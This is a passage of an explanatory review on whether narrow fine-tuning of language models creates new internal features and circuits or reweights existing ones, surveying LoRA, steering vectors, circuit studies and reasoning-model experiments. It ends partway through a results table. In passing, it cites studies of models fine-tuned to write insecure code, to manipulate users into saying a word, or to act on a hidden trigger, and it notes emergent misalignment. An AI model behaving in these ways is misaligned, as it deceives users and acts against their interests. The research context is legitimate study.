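# Does narrow fine-tuning create new internal machinery or reweight existing features?

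## What fine-tuning changes inside a model, and what would count as new

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further, usually on a much smaller dataset, after it has already learned from a large one. Companies and researchers use it to turn a general language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, into a chat assistant or a coding tool. In narrow fine-tuning, the examples all share one topic, format or behaviour, but the effects can be broader. For example, training on bad examples from a single domain can make a model behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

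Researchers agree that narrow fine-tuning changes what a model does, but disagree about what happens inside it. Fine-tuning might turn existing parts of the base model up or down, connect them differently, or build parts that were not there before. Here, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if someone had already trained it to chat. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "new" for several different changes.

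### What a model is made of

A language model consists of numbers called weights, arranged in matrices. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model reads. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a text by multiplying by the weights and applying simple functions, so they differ from one text to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the activations change as a result.

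Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a vector that depends only on the token. Each layer applies one matrix to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back through another matrix. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers added. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. They alternate with layers of neurons, units that take a weighted sum z of their inputs and apply a nonlinear function to it, such as ReLU, which is max(0, z).

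A layer's output stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so it can directly affect a layer much further on. Elhage and colleagues describe this link by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix. The product, which they call virtual weights, measures how strongly the later layer reads the earlier layer's output. Changing either matrix changes the link without adding parts to the model.

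A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something. In a language model, it might stand for a topic or a tone. The definition comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image-recognition network and found units that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dogs' heads. Features joined by weighted connections form a circuit. In the image network, for example, wheel detectors and window detectors feed a car detector. *Zoom In* presented these claims as speculative and reported a case that complicates them, a single neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of neurons as well as in single ones, often with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of candidate directions.

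On this definition, a feature is new when the model computes something it did not compute before fine-tuning and writes the result along some direction in the vector space. The direction itself cannot be new, because every direction in the space exists before fine-tuning starts.

### How fine-tuning edits the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. It does this by minimising −Σ log p(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the dataset's answer, and p is the probability the model gives that answer (Chopra, 2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*). SFT on answers written by a stronger model is usually called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. RL can therefore reinforce only what the model produces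 at least occasionally, while SFT can train it on text it would hardly ever have written.

Both methods can adjust every weight. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, ΔW. Many narrow fine-tuning runs restrict ΔW in advance with a method called LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and replaces it in use with

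W + BA

where only B and A learn. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model begins fine-tuning exactly as it was.

The rank r limits what the update can do at each matrix. A reduces an input vector x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into an addition to the output, so the update can respond to at most r directions of the input and change the output along at most r directions. In GPT-3 such a matrix can be 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights, while a rank-one update to it has 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried. The rank does not limit the size of the addition or how later layers use it, and a model with LoRA on many matrices gets a separate low-rank update at each. After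 training, one can add BA to W permanently, which leaves a matrix of the same shape in which the update is no longer visibly separate.

### Four changes behind two words

Suppose a base model has a feature that is active on legal text and makes the output more formal. Fine-tuning could change how the model handles this feature in at least four ways.

1. Strengthening. Legal text activates the feature as before, only more strongly, and the output becomes stiffer.
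2. New triggers. The feature now fires on recipes too, and recipes come out sounding like contracts.
3. Rewiring. The feature fires when it always did, but it now also feeds a part of the model that used to ignore it, say an existing feature for advice to see a lawyer.
4. New computation. The model registers something that it did not register before, for instance that a contract ends before it begins.

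Reweighting means strengthening or weakening existing features, or giving them new triggers, without computing any new feature. New machinery means a feature or connection that computes something the base model did not. New computation is a clear case of new machinery, and rewiring is a borderline case.

New triggers and rewiring are less distinct than the list suggests, because they can be two descriptions of the same change. If the legal feature starts to fire on recipes, some earlier feature that responds to recipes has probably gained a link to it. That link gives the existing legal feature a new trigger and the existing recipe feature a new destination.

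### A toy example

We can define the difference between reweighting and new computation exactly in a very small network with two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Reweighting them can produce any output of the form pa + qb + r, where p and q are the strengths of the features and r is a constant.

Suppose fine-tuning requires the output to be the exclusive or (XOR) of features a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. No choice of p, q and r makes pa + qb + r equal this. With both features off, the output is r, so r must be 0. With only a on, the output is p + r, so p must be 1, and by the same reasoning q must be 1. With both on, the output is then 2 instead of 0.

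Adding a cut-off to the sum does not solve the problem. If the network outputs "yes" exactly when the sum exceeds some threshold t, the two "yes" cases require p + r > t and q + r > t, which together give p + q + 2r > 2t. The two "no" cases require r ≤ t and p + q + r ≤ t, which together give p + q + 2r ≤ 2t, contradicting the first result. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of this limit in 1969, and according to the textbook chapter *The XOR Problem*, funding agencies took it as evidence that neural networks were a dead end.

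Now add one unit, c = max(0, a + b − 1), and let the output be a + b − 2c.

| a | b | c = max(0, a + b − 1) | a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows come out right. The unit c is on only when both features are on, and subtracting it twice removes the unwanted 2. In lecture slides on feedforward networks, Kang solves the same problem with a hidden layer of two units. One is enough here because the output still receives a and b directly, just as later layers of a transformer can read old features from the residual stream. Olah and colleagues report circuits in their image network that compute XOR over high-level visual features.

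The new unit needs four numbers: a weight of 1 from a, a weight of 1 from b, a constant of −1, and a weight of −2 to the output. Ordinary fine-tuning does not add neurons to a model, so it would have to give these weights to an existing neuron that was doing little. The neuron's incoming weights fill one row of a matrix and its outgoing weights fill one column of another, and a change to a single row or column has rank one. (The constant can be a weight on an entry that always equals 1.) A rank-one LoRA update to each matrix could therefore build c. Raising p from 1 to 1,000 would change the weights far more, but the network would still compute only a weighted sum of a and b. The size of a weight change therefore does not determine whether it creates new machinery or reweights existing features.

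These weights are easy to write by hand, and *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that training can find them in an idealised case. Pretraining has already given m hidden units the right directions, and one spare unit starts tiny and pointing in a random direction. The target needs all m old features plus one that is missing. The output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, and in the limit the paper analyses, the old units keep their directions while the spare unit turns towards the missing feature. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions and does not depend on m.

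Their analysis also shows that the output weights on the old features shift early in fine-tuning to compensate for the missing feature, and settle at their correct values only as the new unit forms. This matters for inspecting real models, because an early check would find reweighting even though training ends with a new unit beside intact old ones. The proof assumes a two-layer network, random inputs and orthogonal features, so it shows that gradient training can build such a unit, but not how often this happens in language models.

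"New feature" sometimes has a weaker meaning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reusing old features, refining them, and learning new ones. It shows that the size of the weights before pretraining, particularly in the earlier layers, affects which of these a network does well. But the proofs are for diagonal linear networks, whose output is always a weighted sum of the inputs, so they could never compute "exactly one of a and b", however long they trained. In that theory, a new feature is an input dimension that the fine-tuning task uses and the pretraining task did not. Two papers can therefore both report that fine-tuning learns new features when only one of them describes something that would count as new in the toy example.

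### Why rewiring is the disputed case

In a variant of the toy example, the base model already computes c, "both a and b", for some other purpose, and the output already reads a + b. Fine-tuning adds only one connection, the weight of −2 from c to the output. All the features are old, but the output is now "exactly one of a and b", which the network had never computed. Whether this counts as reuse or as something new depends on whether we judge by the network's features or by what it can compute.

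In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ask whether fine-tuning produces entirely new capabilities or modulates old ones. They define a capability as a function f whose output a linear map can recover from some layer of the model. If fine-tuning leaves f in place and adds a further step g, so that the model computes g(f(x)), they call g a "wrapper" and treat f as an old capability. In one of their examples, a model that can count how often one letter occurs in a string is fine-tuned to count a different letter. The two counts always differ by the same amount in the fine-tuning data, so the model can succeed by adding that amount to its old count. Calling this reuse seems right, but their formal definition doesn't explicitly limit how much g may compute. If f supplies a and b, a g that computes "exactly one of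 a and b" could also count as a wrapper, even though it needs a unit that the base model lacked.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights on arithmetic and similar tasks. At each stage, they extracted the circuit that mattered most for the task. The circuit's nodes, which are components of the model, mostly stayed the same. Its edges, the connections between those components, changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes in the three tasks for which they chart the comparison. They emphasize these changes in the connections and describe the outcome as a new circuit.

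That description depends on how they drew the circuit. They scored every edge by its estimated influence on the output and kept the top 5 per cent, so an "added" edge may be an old, weak connection that rose past the cut-off. Weights in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so there is often no clear point at which a connection begins to exist. Unchanged nodes don't prove that fine-tuning built nothing new either, because each node is a whole component, which may compute something different after fine-tuning while keeping its place in the circuit.

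So counting old and new parts can't show whether fine-tuning created new machinery. A more useful test is whether the fine-tuned model computes something that no rescaling of the base model's features could have produced, given how later layers already used them. The toy network with one new connection passes this test, but the letter-counting model that adds a constant does not.

### Weights, features and behaviour

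Researchers can use three kinds of evidence. The most direct is the weight difference, ΔW. With access to both models, they can subtract one's weights from the other's and measure how large ΔW is, how many weights did not change, and where the changes are. For example, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) took the square root of the summed squared changes in each layer's attention matrices and found the largest changes in the last layers. Researchers can use this measurement to locate the change, but not to distinguish a new unit from an amplified existing one, as the four numbers in the toy example show.

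Evidence about features comes from model diffing, which means running the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing their activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* also applies the term to changes in a model's internal algorithms. One tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, a dictionary of directions that researchers train on both models at once. How much a model appears to have changed can depend heavily on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned Google's small model Gemma 3 1B on a task about logical inference and compared it with its base. In a late layer, the raw activation vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means that they point the same way. When Chopra converted the same activations into lists of features, using a sparse autoencoder made for the base model, the similarity was 0.557. Both numbers are correct. A slight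 movement of the vector can push many features across the threshold at which they switch on, which lowers the second similarity much more than the first.

Behaviour is easier to observe than features or weights, but it is the least direct evidence of a model's internal machinery. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked all three through the same training runs. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half, but they still represented the dropped rules as equivalent to the kept ones until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. The weights kept drifting long after the output had settled. Similarly, a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone stopped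 writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. These experiments remove a behaviour, so they do not directly test whether fine-tuning can add machinery. But they make it unsafe to infer from a change in behaviour that the underlying features have changed.

### The two main positions

According to the reuse view, pretraining has already supplied the features and nearly all the useful connections, and narrow fine-tuning mostly changes which of them are active and how strongly. Zhao and colleagues describe a common version, the Surface Alignment Hypothesis, in which SFT mainly draws out abilities the model already had.

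On the construction view, fine-tuning can give a model features or connections that compute something the base model did not, even when the weights have barely changed. This view is compatible with fine-tuning also reusing a great deal of what the base model already had.

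## The case that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for a strong form of the reuse view, in which post-training cannot bring out an ability that the model did not gain in pretraining, whether the method is reinforcement learning, distillation or prompting. Part of the case is that fine-tuning needs little data. In an earlier study, LIMA, 1,000 examples were enough to align a model with users' preferences, which is easy to explain if the model already had the underlying abilities. On this view, making a model much more capable requires better pretraining.

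The claim that fine-tuning elicits what pretraining built is nearly true by definition, because something must already exist to be elicited. The stronger claim, that fine-tuning does nothing else, is worth testing.

### Wrappers in small models

Jain and colleagues tested this in models small enough to study internally. They pretrained transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. In one setting, 99.9 per cent of the counting questions were about the letter *a* and the rest were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*, on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

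The models learned the shortcut. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting the 5 to 15 neurons that made up the wrapper restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the new ability to count *b*. A linear probe, a simple readout trained on a model's activations, could also still recover the count of *a* from the fine-tuned model.

They then measured how quickly the old skill returned under further training. Models whose pretraining data contained plenty of *b* went back to counting *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count *b* and then trained to count *a*, took 4,500 and needed a higher learning rate. So in the case where the wrapper account matters most, models with the hidden skill needed about a third fewer steps than the comparison model.

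Jain and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using English text. They pretrained small models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. One of these models began the last stage with twists in 12 per cent of its stories and reached 56 per cent after 30 steps and 69 per cent after 300. A control model, pretrained on data without twists, also began at 12 per cent but reached only 31 and 44 per cent at the same points. Since both models started from the same behaviour, the difference probably comes from something the first model retained from pretraining.

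But the models sometimes learned a skill they had hardly practised before, instead of reusing an old one. They learned to count *b* itself when the learning rate was higher and the count of *b* in the strings did not always follow from the count of *a*.

Later work found that the pretrained representations beneath the wrapper can eventually decay. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, models stopped using half of a grammar long before they lost their representations of it. The time needed to suppress the behaviour grew as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time before the representations decayed grew as 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes about ten times as many steps and decay about a hundred times as many. This fits the earlier finding that old skills survive best when the learning rate is low. Luo and colleagues attribute the decay to random noise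 that builds up over many updates, and they were able to delay or prevent it by penalising movement away from the pretrained weights.

### One circuit in two models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the question in a full-size language model, LLaMA-7B. The model had to track which object is in which box. After reading that the apple is in box F, along with six similar statements, it should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". LLaMA-7B was right 66 per cent of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent of the time.

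In the base model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and others use it to fetch the object. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. The circuit scored 66 per cent, the same as the whole base model. The same heads in the arithmetic models scored 72 and 73 per cent, better than the whole base model. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

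They then ran a base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy. This is weak evidence of reuse, because those heads write the answer itself into the residual stream and the base model only has to read it out. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position gives better evidence, because it also raised accuracy substantially even though the base model still had to fetch the object with its own heads. The two models must therefore encode position in much the same way, and fine-tuning must have improved the signal.

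Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works. Fine-tuning did strengthen the original 72 heads. But when they searched the arithmetic models for circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus about a hundred more. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones and already existed in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have added them to the circuit, which requires new triggers or rewiring as well as strengthening.

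Wang and colleagues, who found that a circuit's edges changed more than its nodes, argued that such studies had picked tasks at which the base model was already good. If the model mostly fails a task, it may have no mechanism for fine-tuning to enhance. The base model mostly failed their own arithmetic tasks, and fine-tuning changed the connections in the middle layers a great deal but hardly changed the early layers. Even for these tasks, though, the base model had some relevant structure, since its circuits stayed more stable than those of a randomly initialised network when the researchers altered the numbers and operators in the prompts. Prakash and colleagues' result therefore holds for a skill that the base model partly has, but it may not extend to one that it lacks.

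### The steering-vector argument

Circuit studies compare many components at once, so people can disagree about what counts as the same circuit. Another argument for reuse avoids this problem because it concerns only what fine-tuning adds. It applies to LoRA and has four steps.

1. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds BAx to its output, where x is the input.
2. If BAx is nearly the same for every x, a fixed vector v can replace it. An update of this kind cannot detect anything, because it adds the same v whatever the model reads.
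3. Adding v to the residual stream is steering, and every layer that reads the stream afterwards still has its base weights.
4. So the base model's own weights do all the work of turning v into new behaviour, and whatever v sets off was already there.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second step. Out-of-context reasoning means using a conclusion that follows from the fine-tuning data but doesn't appear in it. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities can later name the city and answer questions about it. Other models in the study learned to make risky choices and then described themselves as risk-seeking, or learned a mathematical function from examples and then described it in words.

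The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value, even though the adapter's rank of 64 allowed them to point in many different directions. In the model trained to play safe, this direction lined up with words such as "cautious" and with words for lowering or reducing in several languages.

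An adapter whose outputs lie along one line could still push harder on some tokens than on others, or in the opposite direction. To find out how much this matters, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the LoRA adapter with a single vector extracted from its outputs. On the function-learning task, the vector matched LoRA in the early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well, so the rest of what LoRA had learned evidently mattered too. Vectors that they trained directly did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed the out-of-context test. For the cities and functions, however, they added the vector only at the code name, so they supplied by hand a trigger that an ordinary fine-tuned model would have to learn.

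Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to models that describe their own trained habits. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may say that its code is insecure. The scores below are the share of answers that showed this self-knowledge. In the two word games, a model was trained to trick the user into saying a chosen word.

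| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector produces much of the effect here, but the extracted vector again falls short of LoRA on three of the four tasks, and the larger adapter still does better on the word games. Bozoukov and colleagues also compared vectors for risky choices and insecure code in the same model and found them almost unrelated, with most cosine similarities near zero. If fine-tuning amplifies something already in the model in these cases, it isn't a general feature for self-knowledge.

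### Reasoning with almost no new weights

Mathematical reasoning is a harder case for the reuse view, because developers of reasoning models had presented it as an ability that reinforcement learning (RL) creates. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and used RL to train only one steering vector per layer. They compared the result with LoRA and full fine-tuning on GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and the harder MATH. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when training and test problems came from the same set.

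| Problems | Model | Base | Vectors only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
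| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The jump from about 1 per cent to more than 70 probably overstates how much reasoning changed. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and inside a box, so a base model that solved a problem but ignored the format would have scored nothing. The comparison with full fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. The vectors recovered most of full fine-tuning's gain in every row and exceeded it in one. But they fell five to seven points short in five of the eight rows, and something other than constant vectors must account for that gap.

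Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL strengthens reasoning skills the pretrained network already had. Their scores show that steering vectors are enough for most of the gain. They acknowledge that their conclusion also depends on a "working assumption", which they do not test, that a steering vector can amplify features but cannot create them.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) worked out what some of these vectors do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training a vector at every layer gave an average of 42.9 per cent across six benchmarks, against 43.8 for full fine-tuning. A vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unmodified base model's accuracy by 10 to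 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Nothing inside the model had changed, so in this case the ability was already there. Ending prompts with "Step" also helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less. The penultimate layer's vector did more than the last layer's and worked partly through the neurons of the final block, so choosing a good first word doesn't explain everything.

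Fine-tuning may need even less than a vector per layer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K by using RL to train 13 numbers, which control fixed random mixtures of the directions along which the model's matrices already act most strongly. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which seems far too little to describe a way of solving word problems but could be enough to select one. However, a small count can't settle whether training built something new, since the XOR unit in the toy network needed only four numbers. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every detail of its example answers, whereas the reward in RL identifies what matters for the task.

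SFT can also do a lot with a small update, though not one that small. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, using a rank-one adapter on every matrix in every layer. The adapter had less than 0.03 per cent as many weights as the model, but it recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The lowest figure comes from the competition exam AIME, where the base model scored 23 per cent, the adapter 50 per cent and full fine-tuning 60 per cent, equivalent to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30.

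At each matrix, the rank-one adapter adds a vector with a fixed direction, but the vector's size depends on how strongly the input matches the direction that A reads. This makes the adapter different from a steering vector, although people sometimes treat rank-one adapters as steering vectors. The model gained 448 small detectors, one for each matrix, and many of them were active on particular things, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables. These detectors are new links from what a layer reads to what it writes, so the second step of the steering-vector argument fails. When Ward, Riechers and Shai tried to steer the model with the adapter's directions, the results were inconclusive, and they saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength. The experiment is good evidence that most of the improvement needs only a small change, but much weaker evidence that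 the change was only amplification.

### A direction that produces backtracking

The most direct search for a reused feature concerns backtracking, where a reasoning model stops partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek R1. They collected 300 of its reasoning traces, had GPT-4o mark each backtrack, and ran the original base model over the same text. They then computed a direction from the base model's activations alone, by averaging its layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack and subtracting their average over the traces in general.

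When added to the reasoning model, this direction reliably produced backtracking, about as well as a direction computed from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The first direction did not work by directly raising the probability of "Wait", and it had a much larger effect than any of five comparison treatments, including random noise and vectors for other reasoning steps. Noise also had some effect, which suggests that this model starts backtracking easily.

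Neither this direction nor the one computed from the reasoning model produced backtracking in the base model, so strengthening an existing feature cannot be the whole explanation. Ward, Lin and colleagues infer that fine-tuning made an existing representation an input to a backtracking mechanism. The title calls this repurposing. The experiment is fair evidence that fine-tuning reuses features, but it also implies a connection that the base model lacked. It is still unknown whether the backtracking mechanism itself existed before fine-tuning.

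The direction may already promote words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the base model without this showing up in their measurements. They counted how often each model wrote these words. If the base model almost never writes "wait" in the middle of a solution, the direction could make the word a thousand times more likely and the count would still be near zero. In that case, the connection would predate fine-tuning, which would have raised the word's baseline probability. Measuring the probability of "wait" in the steered base model, partway through one of the reasoning model's own traces, would show whether the connection was already there.

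The direction also only partly explains the backtracking. It was active across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or failed to backtrack with it. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof. Evidence from the same model suggests that not every direction carries over so well. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction that controls cognitive biases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not transfer cleanly to the reasoning model. Those two models share a base, though, and either one could have moved away from it.

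### Could steering produce something the model never did?

The last step of the steering-vector argument moves from "the weights were already there" to "the ability was already there". These are different claims, as the toy network from earlier shows. Its extra unit was c = max(0, a + b − 1), and its output was a + b − 2c. If pretraining had left the unit's constant at −5 instead of −1, the unit would never fire, because a + b is never more than 2, and the network would output a + b. Adding a fixed 4 to the unit's input would make the unit max(0, a + b − 1) again, and the network would output 1 when exactly one of a and b is on and 0 otherwise.

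Although every weight stayed frozen and the addition was the same for every input, the network now computes a function it had never computed on any input. Pretraining may not have prepared the unit for this. A unit that never fires gets no training signal, so its weights could still have their random initial values. A large language model has many units and attention heads, and training a vector might find some that compute something useful by accident.

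Wang, Engels and colleagues report two results that make this a practical worry. First, a learned vector for "City 12345" had very low similarity to the difference between the model's activations on "London" and on the code name. The two should be similar if the vector works by activating the model's existing representation of London. Training again from a different random seed also produced a noticeably different vector. The second result comes from a task in which a model had to make risky choices only when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Training a fixed vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, produced this behaviour almost perfectly on prompts like those in training. The vector seems to have worked by changing the last token's attention queries, because the behaviour disappeared when the researchers restored the base model's queries. The base weights detected the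 trigger, but the base model had probably never used it to decide whether to make risky choices.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, however, has some evidence that the choice of vector matters. At two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained new vectors that had to be at right angles to the original, and neither performed as well. They also moved whole sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the chat version 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors, which would be surprising if they exploited quirks of the base model that further training could easily disturb. But vectors from the math version of the 7B model made the chat version worse.

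Prompting is the simplest control. If ordinary text can bring out the same behaviour in the base model, as "To" did for part of the reasoning gain, the ability did not depend on an unusual internal state. Researchers can also check whether the steered activations stay within the range that the base model reaches on normal text, since activations far outside it may turn on units that pretraining never used. Training vectors in a randomly initialised network of the same size would show how much steering can achieve without pretraining.

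The most informative control would adapt Jain and colleagues' experiment to plot twists. Researchers would pretrain two models on the same stories, except that one would never see a twist, and then train a steering vector in each model to produce twists. If the vectors worked equally well, successful steering would be weak evidence of what pretraining supplied. If steering worked only in the model that saw twists, the result would directly support the working assumption behind the reasoning experiments, at least for that ability.

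## The case that fine-tuning can build new components

On the construction view, fine-tuning can build new components, though hardly anyone claims that it always does. Whether it does depends mainly on the training signal, how far the training data lies from what the base model can already do, and how long training continues. A long run of SFT on answers that the model would never have written is more likely to add components than a short run of RL on problems that it sometimes solves, which should mostly reuse existing ones.

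Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that knowing whether a method is SFT or RL is not enough to tell whether it builds new capabilities or reuses existing ones. SFT copies answers that may come from people, a search procedure or a stronger model, and these sources differ in how much they contain that the model lacked. RL on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it may only make rare good answers common. RL combined with search or outside tools can do more than that.

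### Rebuilding reasoning models from their base models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two training signals, RL and SFT, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to match the performance of nine reasoning models using the corresponding base models. Four of the reasoning models had learned by RL alone (the Open-Reasoner-Zero, or ORZ, models), four by SFT on answers from DeepSeek R1 (the R1-Distill models), and one, QwQ-32B, by SFT followed by RL.

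For each pair, they built a hybrid in three steps.

1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into kinds. They averaged its activations over each sentence and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 entries in its dictionary. Each entry stands for a kind of reasoning step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result.
2. They trained one steering vector for each kind. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's solutions and found the tokens where the two models predicted different continuations. They then trained the vectors, together with a small network that sets their strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token.
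3. They let the base model write, with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they differ, the sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks a kind of step, and the matching vector goes into the base model at one layer, a little over a third of the way through.

If a few nudges at the right moments make the base model perform like the reasoning model, the base model probably already had the abilities and training taught it when to use them. "Recovery" is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and the average recovery across MATH500, GSM8K and another 1,000 MATH problems.

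| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Average recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81 |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62 |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19 |
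| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20 |

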